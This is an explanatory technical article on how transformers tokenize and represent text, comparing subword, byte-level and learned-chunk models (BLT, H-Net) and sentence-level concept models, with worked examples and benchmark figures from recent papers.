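# Tokens, latent spaces and AI reasoning beyond natural language

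## How a language model represents text and thought

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass text through many similar layers in sequence. They process text in short pieces, generate it one piece at a time, and work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps in words before answering. People can read these steps, which helps them find mistakes and catch misbehaviour.

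A transformer computes on long lists of numbers and returns to text only at the end of each pass. Research is growing fast on whether models would reason or control robots better if more of this work stayed in numerical form, or if they read and predicted units other than fragments of words. Reasoning in numbers instead of words is informally called neuralese. Judging these proposals requires knowing what they would change, so this section follows one short sentence all the way through a model.

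### One sentence through a transformer

Before a language model processes a sentence such as "Fred drove to the bank", a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, word fragments or single characters (Quanta Magazine, 2025). These five words are common, so each would probably be one token, while a rare word would be split into several. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which most developers build by repeatedly merging fragments that often occur side by side. If each word is one token, the model receives five whole numbers, which are the tokens' positions in that list.

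Each token's number picks out a row of a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps two thousand numbers in a small model and many more in a large one. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a place to cash a cheque.

The layers then add context. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the computation in two lines. Every position in the sentence carries one vector, x, and each layer adds to it twice:

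x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Attention moves information between positions. The layer uses the vector at each position to compute three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at "bank" with the keys at "bank" and every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. A mask blocks all later positions, so information can move to "bank" from "Fred" or from an earlier sentence about a fishing pole, but not from "bank" back to "Fred". The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to the original width. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

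To predict the token after "bank", the model passes the last layer's hidden state at "bank" to the output layer, which holds one vector for every item in the vocabulary. In a simplified example, suppose the hidden state is (1.5, 0.5) and the vocabulary has only three words: "of" with the output vector (2, 0), "to" with (0, 2) and "and" with (1, 1). Multiplying the hidden state by each output vector, number by number, and adding the products gives scores of 3, 1 and 2. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. The most likely word, "of", fits a river bank, as in "the bank of the river".

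A sampler picks one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the sentence. The model then runs again to predict the next token. The software caches the keys and values from earlier positions, so only the new token has to pass through the layers.

### Why writing things down helps

Information in this loop moves only upward through the layers. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that later positions can use a state from layer 20 only in layers above 20, so layer 5 has no access to it. The top layer's output does not enter the cache. Only the sampled token carries information from the top of the stack back to the bottom.

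*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story about Fred, who has taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, gave advice suited to a river bank. But when asked whether he would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues connect the mistake to an earlier study of Gemma2-9B, a smaller Google model, in which the state at "bank" mixed both meanings in the shallow layers and settled on the river only in the deep ones. When the model processed later words, its shallow layers could not use the settled meaning, and the easy association between banks and cash machines took effect first.

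Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that newer models rarely make this mistake, but still hold that the limit lies in the architecture. They are plainly right about the wiring, but it is harder to say how much the limit affects performance in practice, because models can learn shortcuts during training. For some problems that involve tracking a changing state, proofs show that the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, though they don't show that a model will learn the solution in training.

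A model can get around the limit by writing. If it writes "he is at the river", those words enter at the first layer and every layer can use them. In chain of thought, the model does this at length, writing out reasoning steps before its answer. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes each step as a collapse, in which a whole hidden state shrinks to one token that the model writes out and then reads again as ordinary text.

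A chain of thought greatly increases the number of operations a model can perform in sequence. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a review of the debate, counts five sequential operations per layer, so Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model with 94 layers, performs 470 in one pass. Over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to 470,000 in sequence, with a single token linking each pass to the next.

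A language model may fail to retain information it has not written down. Mozer and colleagues had Gemini 3 (Fast) think of a number between 1 and 100 and answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. Writing the number down does not always prevent such errors. A version that reasons before answering settled on 42 in its written reasoning, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42.

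### Latent space, and two ways between vectors and symbols

The vectors inside the stack, called hidden states, are in a latent space. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this for language models as the family of spaces that hidden states occupy, and contrasts it with the "explicit" or "verbal" space of tokens. A sentence traces a path through latent space, and the output layer projects the end of that path back into token space.

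The term "latent space" has an older use in image generation, where it describes models that learn to compress pictures and rebuild them. This training tends to give the latent space a smooth layout, so a point halfway between two pictures usually decodes to a plausible blend. A language model instead learns to predict the next token, an objective that does not impose such a layout on its hidden states.

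The simplest way to tell what a hidden state contains is vocabulary projection. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can take one from the middle of the stack and feed it to the output layer early, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) explains. The best-known form of this method is the logit lens. In the three-word example, a middle layer might hold the state (0.5, 0.5) at "bank". All three words then score 1 and get a third of the probability each, so the projection shows no preference at that depth.

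These readings need careful interpretation. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to such tools for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Readings from early layers are the least reliable because training doesn't prepare those layers' states for the output layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, addresses this with a "Jacobian lens", which measures how a small change at one layer shifts the final hidden state, averaged over a thousand prompts, and uses the result to correct the projection. It finds meaningful words at layers where the logit lens produces nonsense, but roughly the first third of the model remains unreadable.

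Traffic in the other direction, from a continuous vector to a discrete symbol, often relies on vector quantisation. The method keeps a learned list of reference vectors, the codebook, and replaces any new vector with the number of the nearest entry. Here is a codebook with four entries, applied to the vector (3, 1):

| Code | Entry | Squared distance from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 9 + 1 = 10 |
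| 2 | (4, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | (0, 3) | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The vector (3, 1) receives code 2. This replaces two 16-bit numbers, 32 bits in all, with a choice among four codes, which takes 2 bits. Decoding returns (4, 0), an error of one unit in each direction. The vector (3.4, 0.2) also receives code 2, so the difference between the two vectors is lost. Near a boundary, almost identical vectors can receive different codes. For example, (3, 1.4) receives code 2 and (3, 1.6) receives code 4. A larger codebook reduces these errors, and training moves the entries towards the regions where real data cluster. With a codebook, a patch of an image or a stretch of robot movement becomes an item from a fixed list, so a transformer can predict it the same way it predicts a text token.

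### The bandwidth argument

Much of the case for reasoning without words rests on one calculation, which appears on the first page of *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Choosing one token from a vocabulary of N conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is about 15 bits for a vocabulary of about 32,000. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, at 16 bits per number, occupies 40,960 bits, some 2,700 times as much.

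Enlarging the vocabulary adds little information per token, since doubling it adds only one bit. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) estimates that a token from a vocabulary of 150,000 entries carries about 17 bits. A token carries the maximum for its vocabulary only if every entry is equally likely. In the example with Fred, three equally likely words would give 1.6 bits, while probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24% give 1.2. Once the sampler has picked "of", the first layer also receives no information that "and" was a serious candidate. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning Beyond Language* that words such as "so" and "the" keep a written chain of thought grammatical but contribute little to the reasoning.

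The arithmetic is correct, but the 15 bits describe only the route from the top of the stack to the bottom. Wang and colleagues stress that hidden states from earlier positions stay in the cache, where higher layers can read them through attention at nearly full width. However, the model can't process those states again from the bottom of the stack.

The discarded bits may not have been worth keeping. *13 Arguments* suggests that tokens may divide the vector space into just the bins that matter, and that a fresh start at each token may free the early layers to specialise. Its author still finds it hard to believe that symbols for human speech sounds are the best medium for a machine that computes with rich vectors, but this is an intuition that the arithmetic cannot confirm.

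### Why storage size is not usable information

A 16-bit number takes up 16 bits whether or not anything depends on its last digits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in a formula for the capacity of one vector, d × log₂ B, where d is the number of coordinates that have an effect and B is the number of distinguishable values in each. If all 2,560 coordinates have an effect and each has 65,536 distinguishable values, the capacity is the full 40,960 bits. If only 100 have an effect, with four distinguishable values each, it is 200 bits. That would still be thirteen times the capacity of a token, but only about half a per cent of the full 40,960 bits.

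Measurements fall between these extremes. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and adjusted one input vector until the model, starting from that vector, reproduced a chosen text. The vector for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits. The best vectors let the model reproduce 512 tokens from a book with at least 99% accuracy, and reduced its uncertainty about the text by about 2,120 bits, or 6.5% of the vector's storage. For strings of random words, the length fell to 316 tokens, but the reduction in uncertainty was about the same. How much text fits in a vector apparently depends on how unpredictable the text is to the model. Reaching these figures took a separate search for each text; encoders that compress text in a single pass rarely achieve more than tenfold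 compression without loss.

A model can recover a text from a vector without being able to work with it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the 1% of errors in such experiments tends to fall on the first or second token, after which the model, generating on its own, diverges from the original. They lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at each step. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens from one vector, a gain of about 4,400 bits. They then placed the vector in front of ordinary test questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell even when the model was also given the original text, and performance collapsed almost completely when the model had to write its answers. The vector had steered the model into reciting one passage and was of little use for anything else.

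Those vectors came from an optimiser, but *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined hidden states that a model produces itself. It used 262,144 text samples to estimate how much information the hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B contain. At each layer, the estimate rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. Deeper layers levelled off later and at a higher value. Each layer therefore seems to have its own practical limit on how much information it holds, which cannot be worked out from the number of bits used to store its hidden states.

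Vectors can still carry useful content if the model that produces them is trained for the task they will be used in. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to compress web-search results into a few vectors for an agent, a language model that calls tools over several steps. The training target was the agent's next action, not the original text. Across four question-answering benchmarks, the agent used 70% to 89% fewer tokens and answered more accurately than with the full results. Part of that improvement may come from removing distracting text, so it is not a clean measure of bandwidth. But it suggests that a vector's usefulness depends on whether the network receiving it can use its content, which the figure of 2,700 does not take into account.

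### What a designer can change

Designers can change four things about the path that Fred's sentence took. The first is the unit of input, since a model can read single bytes, or longer chunks whose boundaries it learns, instead of subwords. The second is the unit of prediction, which can grow from one token to several or to a vector for a whole sentence. The third is the form of the intermediate steps, which can be hidden vectors instead of written words. Nobody can read these vectors directly, but the model can feed them back to itself as "continuous thoughts" or refine them by running the same layers again. The fourth is the code for images and movement, which may be a codebook number or a continuous vector. These choices are largely independent, so a model that reads bytes, for example, can still write out its reasoning in plain English.

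## Cutting text into subwords, bytes or learned chunks

Most vocabularies come from byte pair encoding (BPE), which began as a data-compression method in the 1990s. BPE starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample is "bank" five times, "tank" three times, "banks" twice and "sink" twice, 50 letters in all. The letters n and k are next to each other in all twelve words, so they merge first.

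| Merge | New symbol | Times the pair occurs | Symbols left in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nk | 12 | 38 |
| 2 | ank | 10 | 28 |
| 3 | bank | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | tank | 3 | 18 |

"Banks" is now bank + s, while the rarer "sink" is still s + i + nk. The tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so it cuts "tanks" into tank + s and "blank" into b + l + ank. Real tokenizers start from all 256 possible bytes, so a letter missing from the sample, such as the l in "blank", can still be encoded. The model receives one number for "bank" and three other numbers for "blank", and nothing in its input shows that the two words share four letters.

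SuperBPE, a 2025 variant of BPE, can merge across spaces, which ordinary BPE never does, so a frequent phrase can become a single token. On English text, where each letter takes one byte, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) measured 4.57 bytes per token for the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has 128,000 entries, and 6.16 for a SuperBPE tokenizer with 200,000. Without multi-word tokens, enlarging the vocabulary soon adds little to token length. According to *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024), the embedding table quadrupled between Llama 2 and Llama 3, but the average token grew only from 3.7 to 4.4 bytes. The same merging procedure also works on codes for robot movement, which a later section covers.

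### What a fixed vocabulary buys

The obvious benefit of subword tokenization is shorter sequences, but researchers have proposed half a dozen others. In *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) added the supposed benefits one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Two of them mattered. For the first 50,000 training steps, they summed each group of four bytes into a single input, so the model read four times as much text with the same amount of computation. It overtook the ordinary byte model soon after training went back to single bytes, and stayed ahead. Marking where each subword begins also helped, even after they removed the marks. Marking where each subword ends helped more, but only while the marks were present, because an end mark gives the model information about the next byte.

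Three other candidates barely changed the result: extra embedding parameters, positions counted in subwords, and a loss averaged over subwords. A fourth, training the model to predict a whole subword at once, made it worse. So subwords seem to help mainly because they let a model process more text and because their boundaries fall in sensible places. A byte model could in principle have both advantages.

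### What it costs

The clearest fault of subword tokens is in spelling. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, fine-tuned subword and byte models and tested them on CUTE, a set of exercises in spelling and rearranging letters and words. Their subword model with 3 billion parameters swapped letters correctly in 89.5% of random strings but only 18% of ordinary words, while the byte model of the same size got 100% on both. The subword model probably did worse on ordinary words because a common word is one token whose spelling it has to memorise, while a random string is split into very short tokens, often single letters.

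Numbers have a similar problem. Merges follow frequency, so "2000" might be one token and "2017" two, split without regard to place value. Developers work around this with hand-written rules. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (Dauncey and Wattenhofer, 2026) points out that Google's Gemma tokenizers, for example, split every number into digits. The paper also mentions "glitch tokens", very rare entries that end up in large vocabularies.

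The amount of processing a text needs also depends on its language. In UTF-8, the standard encoding of text as bytes, Hindi needs about 2.6 times as many bytes as English for the same content. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate models for six languages on equal budgets and found that the best unit averaged 3.7 bytes for English, 5.7 for Russian and 8.1 for Hindi. Popular multilingual tokenizers, including those of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, use longer tokens than this for English and much shorter ones for Hindi, so a Hindi sentence takes more compute to process. Switching to plain bytes wouldn't fix this, because the model would still have to process about 2.6 times as many bytes for Hindi as for English.

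### What bits per byte can tell

*Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) criticizes the usual way of comparing tokenizers, without disputing these faults. Different tokenizers cut a text into different numbers of tokens, so researchers add up −log₂ of the probability that the model gives each correct token and divide the sum by the number of bytes in the text. Many papers describe the result, bits per byte, as independent of the tokenizer.

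A simple check shows that it isn't. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary of V tokens, so each token takes log₂ V bits to encode. With the figures given above, an untrained byte model scores 8 ÷ 1 = 8 bits per byte, one with the Llama 3 tokenizer 17.0 ÷ 4.57 = 3.7, and one with SuperBPE 17.6 ÷ 6.16 = 2.9. Since all three models are untrained, these differences come from the vocabularies, where BPE has already turned common strings into single entries.

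It's less obvious how much this matters after training, when scores fall below 1. The weak link between bits per byte and ability is more worrying in practice. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one 24-layer network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. Lower bits per byte correlated only weakly with better results on school mathematics (a correlation of −0.30) and two programming tests (−0.28 and −0.22), and not at all on a grammar test (+0.02). Noise in the test results explains part of this weakness, though the grammar test was the least noisy of the four. They traced the cause on multiple-choice questions, where most of the difference between tokenizers was in the total probability a model gave to the listed answers, which doesn't affect which answer it picks.

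Many people also believe that larger models need larger vocabularies. Tao and colleagues argued for this in 2024 using a different score, which they justified by its correlation of 0.989 with bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo recovered the data points and found that the correlation came from pooling small and large models, and that it fell to 0.057 when model size was held constant.

Limisiewicz and colleagues reach the opposite recommendation, based on more than 1,300 trained models. The best unit length fell from 3.7 bytes to 3.3 as the training budget grew twentyfold. At their largest budget, a BPE tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled scored 0.847 bits per byte, compared with 0.848 for the full vocabulary, 0.858 for SuperBPE and 0.903 for single characters. The difference between the first two scores is tiny, and all four include the head start just described. Earlier work on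 SuperBPE also found better task scores alongside worse bits per byte. A more robust result is that the best amount of English training text stayed near 60 bytes per parameter regardless of the unit, so the familiar rule of 20 tokens per parameter holds only for one token length.

### Plain byte models

A plain byte model needs no boundaries. Its embedding table has 256 rows, every layer runs at every byte, and the output layer predicts one of 256 values. ByT5, a Google model from 2022, showed that this design can match subword models. However, it processes about four times as many positions, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the length.

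Wang and colleagues trained byte and subword models at many sizes. The byte models had lower bits per byte than subword models with the same number of parameters, but the subword models always had lower bits per byte when training computation was equal. On 21 question-answering tasks, the byte model with 3 billion parameters averaged 58.6% and the subword model 56.8%, but the byte model used roughly four times the computation. It also had two aids that the subword model lacked: embeddings for short strings of bytes, and an early phase that averaged four bytes into one input, much like the method Gigant and colleagues used.

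Wang and colleagues then gave the subword models extra computation too, by running all their layers four times (a method explained in a later section). This closed most of the gap in bits per byte, and the subword models answered more questions correctly than the byte models at every size. The byte models' advantage at equal size therefore seems to come from the extra computation and not from bytes as such.

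That computation is spread unevenly over the text. In their byte model with 1 billion parameters, the prediction loss is below a tenth of a bit for 57% of bytes, because the end of a word is usually obvious from its beginning, and above 4 bits for 7%. The network also learns to gather information at a few positions near word ends. Forcing seven of its 28 layers to work on averages over spans of about four bytes, with no retraining, hardly changed its scores. Averaging over four subwords damaged the subword model nearly everywhere, but that is a harsher test because four subwords cover about 18 bytes. If a large model can skip most bytes without harm, it makes sense to build the skipping into the design.

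### Byte Latent Transformer: cut where the next byte is hard to guess

The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, from Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta, groups bytes into "patches" of varying length and runs its large network once per patch. A separate byte model with 100 million parameters finds the boundaries. At each position it estimates the probability p of every possible next byte and computes the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which *KazByte* (2026), a paper on adapting Qwen models to Kazakh, writes out as

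H = −Σ p log p

A new patch begins wherever the entropy H exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model is answering the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" and four letters are equally likely to come first. The entropy is then 2 bits. If, after "M", "o" has a probability of 97% and three other letters have 1% each, the entropy drops to 0.24 bits. With a threshold of 1 bit, a patch starts at "M" and continues through "ozart".

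A small encoder processes the bytes. It represents each byte with its own embedding plus embeddings for the strings of three to eight bytes that end at that byte. Within each patch, attention pools the byte vectors into one patch vector. The large transformer takes only these patch vectors as input and returns one output vector for each. A small decoder generates the bytes one at a time. It uses the vectors of the bytes so far as queries and the large model's outputs as keys and values, so letter-level detail does not have to pass through the large model. During generation, BLT checks the entropy after each byte and runs the large transformer only when a new patch begins.

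With 8 billion parameters and equal training computation, BLT averaged 61.1% on seven tasks, against 60.0% for a model with the Llama 3 tokenizer. The gains were much larger on damaged text and spelling. BLT scored 64.3% to the subword model's 56.9% on a version of HellaSwag with added typing noise, where the task is to choose the most plausible ending to a passage. On CUTE, which tests spelling, it scored 54.1% to 27.5%. Llama 3.1 scored only 20.0% on CUTE despite training on sixteen times as much data, so more data alone does not fix the weakness in spelling. BLT was also better at translating into English from languages with little available text (12.7 to 4.7 for Bengali), but worse at translating from English into Vietnamese (23.7 to 28.4).

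BLT can also use longer patches, which a fixed vocabulary can't easily match. Eight-byte patches nearly halve the compute needed to run the model, and Pagnoni and colleagues found that using the saved compute for a bigger inner network beat subword models once training data was plentiful. Limisiewicz and colleagues got less encouraging results from BLT models they trained themselves. A model with 3.3 billion parameters and four-byte patches scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, while one with 6.7 billion parameters and eight-byte patches took about the same compute to run and scored 68.6%. They had removed the embeddings for short strings, which may have hurt the model with longer patches more.

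The entropy rule makes patches too long in repetitive text, such as a list of multiple-choice questions, because the text becomes predictable. For the large run, Pagnoni and colleagues had to reset the small model's context at every new line and look for jumps in entropy instead of high values.

### H-Net: learn the boundaries inside the network

BLT's boundary model trains separately and never finds out whether its cuts helped. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, moved the decision into the main network, which they call H-Net. Bytes first pass through four layers of Mamba-2, a type of network that carries a running summary forward where a transformer would look back with attention. The router then turns the current byte's vector into a query q and the previous byte's vector into a key k, and computes

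p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k))

If q = (1, 0) and k = (0.8, 0.6), the two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.8, so p is 0.1. If k = (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine is −0.6 and p is 0.8. H-Net cuts wherever p is at least 0.5, and the large inner model receives only the vectors at the cuts.

H-Net copies each of the inner model's outputs to every byte position until the next cut. It then adds the encoder's vector for each position and passes the sum to a small decoder, which predicts the next byte.

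Learning where to cut is difficult because a network learns through many small adjustments, and a slight change in p usually doesn't change whether a cut is made. H-Net therefore blends each output with the one before it, in proportions p and 1 − p. A cut with a lower p then has a weaker effect than one with a higher p, so training can adjust p gradually. Without the blending, chunk length fluctuated sharply during training.

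A second term in the training loss keeps the network from starting a chunk at every byte or at none. For a target of one cut every six bytes, this penalty is 6 if every byte starts a chunk, 1.2 if none does, and 1 at the target. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) raises the target from one cut every 5 bytes to one every 6.5 during training, and reports steadier training than with a fixed target.

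The inner model can itself be an H-Net, which gives two levels of chunks. Hwang and colleagues trained all of the following models on the same text with matched computation per byte:

| Model | Parameters | Bits per byte | Average on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword transformer | 760M | 0.756 | 53.3% |
| Plain byte transformer | 210M | 0.859 | 44.1% |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces | 850M | 0.755 | 53.4% |
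| H-Net, one learned level | 680M | 0.755 | 53.6% |
| H-Net, two learned levels | 870M | 0.743 | 55.5% |

The plain byte model has to be small to stay within the budget, which explains much of its poor performance. At the larger scale, the subword transformer, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 55.5% and the two-level H-Net averaged 58.2%. The subword transformer used the old GPT-2 tokenizer, so a modern tokenizer might narrow the gap.

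H-Net's learned boundaries are less impressive than its overall design. With one level, H-Net mostly cuts at spaces, and at the larger scale a version that always cuts at spaces did slightly better, at 57.1% against 56.2%. Learned boundaries help more when spaces don't show where to cut. On a Chinese test of pronoun reference, the two-level H-Net scored 66.3%, the version that cuts at spaces 62.9% and the subword transformer 59.9%. On DNA, H-Net matched ordinary models after training on about 3.6 times less data. The second level sometimes joins phrases like "such as" into one chunk, but H-Net still outputs bytes, unlike the concept-level models in the next section.

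### Learning where to cut by trial and error

Dauncey and Wattenhofer drop the blending and treat each cut as an action in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. Four byte-level transformer layers process the text and estimate the probability of a cut at each position. The system draws the cuts at random from these probabilities. As in H-Net, the inner model receives the vectors at the cuts. The system adds each of the inner model's outputs to the vectors of the following bytes, up to the next cut, and four more layers predict the next byte.

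The reward measures how much the inner model helped predict each byte. It is the log-probability that the full network gave to the correct value, minus the log-probability from a quick guess based on the early layers alone. The subtraction corrects for how hard the text is to predict. Each cut's total is the sum of the rewards for all later bytes, with each byte counting 1% less than the one before. Training subtracts the average total for that position across the batch and makes cuts with above-average totals more likely. Training separately keeps the rate near one cut in five bytes.

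In models with 147 million parameters, this gave 1.297 bits per byte, against 1.299 for cuts copied from a BPE tokenizer, 1.376 for evenly spaced cuts and 1.386 for H-Net's method. The comparison probably understates H-Net's performance because it used transformer layers at the byte level, where Hwang and colleagues had found them far worse than Mamba-2. The tie with BPE is more informative, because the system began with no knowledge of words and learned where to cut, mostly at spaces. On Python code it learned to spend little computation on the Apache licence, a block of legal text that recurs throughout the training data.

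### Is any of the gain in reasoning?

The strongest improvements are in perceiving text. Byte models spell almost perfectly and cope better with typing errors than subword models. They also read text in images better. When Wang and colleagues connected their 3-billion-parameter models to an image encoder, the byte version scored 42.4% on the OCRBench test and the subword version scored 34.7%. Even within CUTE, the benefit doesn't always extend from letters to words. BLT correctly deleted a given word from a sentence 56.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the subword model.

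The best hint of a further advantage comes from programming. BLT solved 35.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, while the subword model solved 31.1%. But Pagnoni and colleagues had lowered BLT's entropy threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 at test time, which cuts the text into more patches and runs the large network more often. They report that this raised task scores. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra computation, as it did for the plain byte models. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, BLT scored slightly lower than the subword model, with 57.4% against 58.1%.

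H-Net's gains of two to three points are harder to dismiss because computation was matched. However, the seven tasks involve things like predicting the last word of a passage, choosing the likelier ending or answering a school science question, and none requires a long derivation. None of the byte-model studies described here trained a model to write out a long chain of thought, so nobody yet knows whether changing the input unit would help or hurt that kind of reasoning.

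## Predicting sentences and concepts instead of words

A more ambitious proposal than learned chunks is to have a model predict ideas first and then find the wording. The hope, as Yu and colleagues express it, is that continuous codes keep the core meaning of a text and discard redundant details of its wording. Experiments can test this, provided that "concept" means more than "several words at once".

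A code for concepts should be nearly the same for paraphrases and translations, such as "Fred drove to the bank", "Fred went to the bank by car" and a French version. It should change substantially when a small edit changes the meaning, such as adding "not". Its parts should also combine in a meaningful way. Replacing "Fred" with "Mary" should shift the code in the same direction whether the person drove or walked, and "Fred saw the bear" should have a different code from "the bear saw Fred". Benchmark scores don't show whether a code has these properties, because a code can lack all of them and still improve a model.

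### Why thought might not need words

Some support for this idea comes from neuroscience. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson pointed out that some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language to brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what other people believe. In healthy people, the brain regions that process language respond little during such tasks.

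Other evidence suggests that words play a larger role in thought. Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman reported in 2013 that people with aphasia had trouble picking out pictures by a single feature, such as everything green, but not by groups that share many features, such as farm animals. Words may help people isolate one property, even if most reasoning doesn't use them. Even if people can think without words, a sentence vector isn't necessarily a good replacement for them.

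In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages, and language-specific features then shaped the output. So a model that learned by predicting tokens already has something like concepts. This shows that representations shared across languages can be learned, but it also weakens the argument for building them in by hand.

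### SONAR and the Large Concept Model

Meta's Large Concept Model treats each sentence as one concept. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues describe it in *Large Concept Models* (2024). They built it on SONAR, an existing system that turns a sentence into a single vector and back. SONAR learned by translating between English and 200 languages and by repairing damaged sentences, with all the information passing through that vector. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) reports that the vector has 1,024 numbers and describes an additional training penalty that pulls together the vectors of sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

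The LCM first cuts a text into sentences, and SONAR's encoder turns each one into a vector. A transformer takes these vectors and predicts the next one, which SONAR's decoder can turn into a sentence in any language it supports. The encoder and decoder do not change during training. Since a sentence averages 10 to 20 tokens, the transformer has at least ten times fewer positions to process than a token-level model would.

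The simplest objective is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true one, xₙ, added up over the document:

L = Σ ‖f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) − xₙ‖²

This objective fails when a text could continue in several ways. Suppose Fred's story has two equally likely next sentences, and each is represented by a single number instead of a vector, 0 for "He put on his boots" and 4 for "He opened the tackle box". A model that always predicts 0 is right half the time and off by 4 the other half, so its average squared error is 8. A model that always predicts 2 is off by 2 every time, so its average squared error is 4. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 2, which may not correspond to any sensible sentence. A token model avoids this because it can give each option a probability of 50% and then sample one.

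Barrault and colleagues saw this in a squared-error model with 1.6 billion parameters. On web text, its predicted vectors were closer to the true ones (a distance of 0.204) than those of their later designs (0.265 for one of them). But when they decoded the vectors into sentences and encoded those again, the distance was 0.261 for both that design and the squared-error model. They also measured how much the preceding text helped predict the generated sentence. The score was 1.13 for the later design and −0.11 for the squared-error model, whose sentences were essentially unrelated to the text before them.

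One remedy is diffusion, a method from image generation. Training mixes the true next vector x with random noise ε and teaches a network g to recover it:

L = ‖x − g(αx + σε, context)‖²

The numbers α and σ set how much of the vector and how much noise go into the mixture. To generate a sentence, the model starts from pure noise and cleans it up in 40 steps. In the example, a half-cleaned value of 1 is more likely to have come from 0 than from 4, so the next step moves it towards 0. The process settles on one sentence instead of stopping between two, and different starting noise can lead to a different sentence.

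The other remedy is vector quantisation in stages. A first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the sentence vector, a second encodes the remaining error, and so on through 64 codebooks of 8,192 entries each. The model can then predict each code kᵢ with a softmax, as it would a token:

L = −Σ log p(kᵢ | k₁, …, kᵢ₋₁, context)

The 64 codes amount to 832 bits per sentence, which is not enough to preserve the wording. Sentences decoded from the codes reached only about 70% of the BLEU score of sentences decoded from the original vectors. BLEU measures overlapping word sequences. A second version predicts the remaining error as a vector and then picks a nearby codebook entry.

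Barrault and colleagues trained all these versions to write short stories from instructions and compared them with a small Llama model trained on the same text. They scored the stories with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference story, and with a separate network that rates coherence from 0 to 1.

| Model | Parameters | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCM, squared error | 1.6B | 23.7 | 0.48 |
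| LCM, codes predicted by softmax | 1.6B | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| LCM, codes picked near a predicted vector | 1.6B | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| LCM, diffusion with one network | 1.6B | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| LCM, diffusion with two networks | 1.6B | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| Token-level Llama | 1.4B | 34.9 | 0.98 |

Diffusion fixes the averaging problem, but the slightly smaller token model still did better on both measures. Barrault and colleagues then scaled the two-network version to 7 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion tokens, and tested it on writing and expanding summaries. They report that it outperformed token models of its size in many languages, without any training in those languages. One would expect this advantage, since SONAR provides the language support. None of these tasks tests mathematics or logic, so the LCM has no reasoning score to compare with a token model's.

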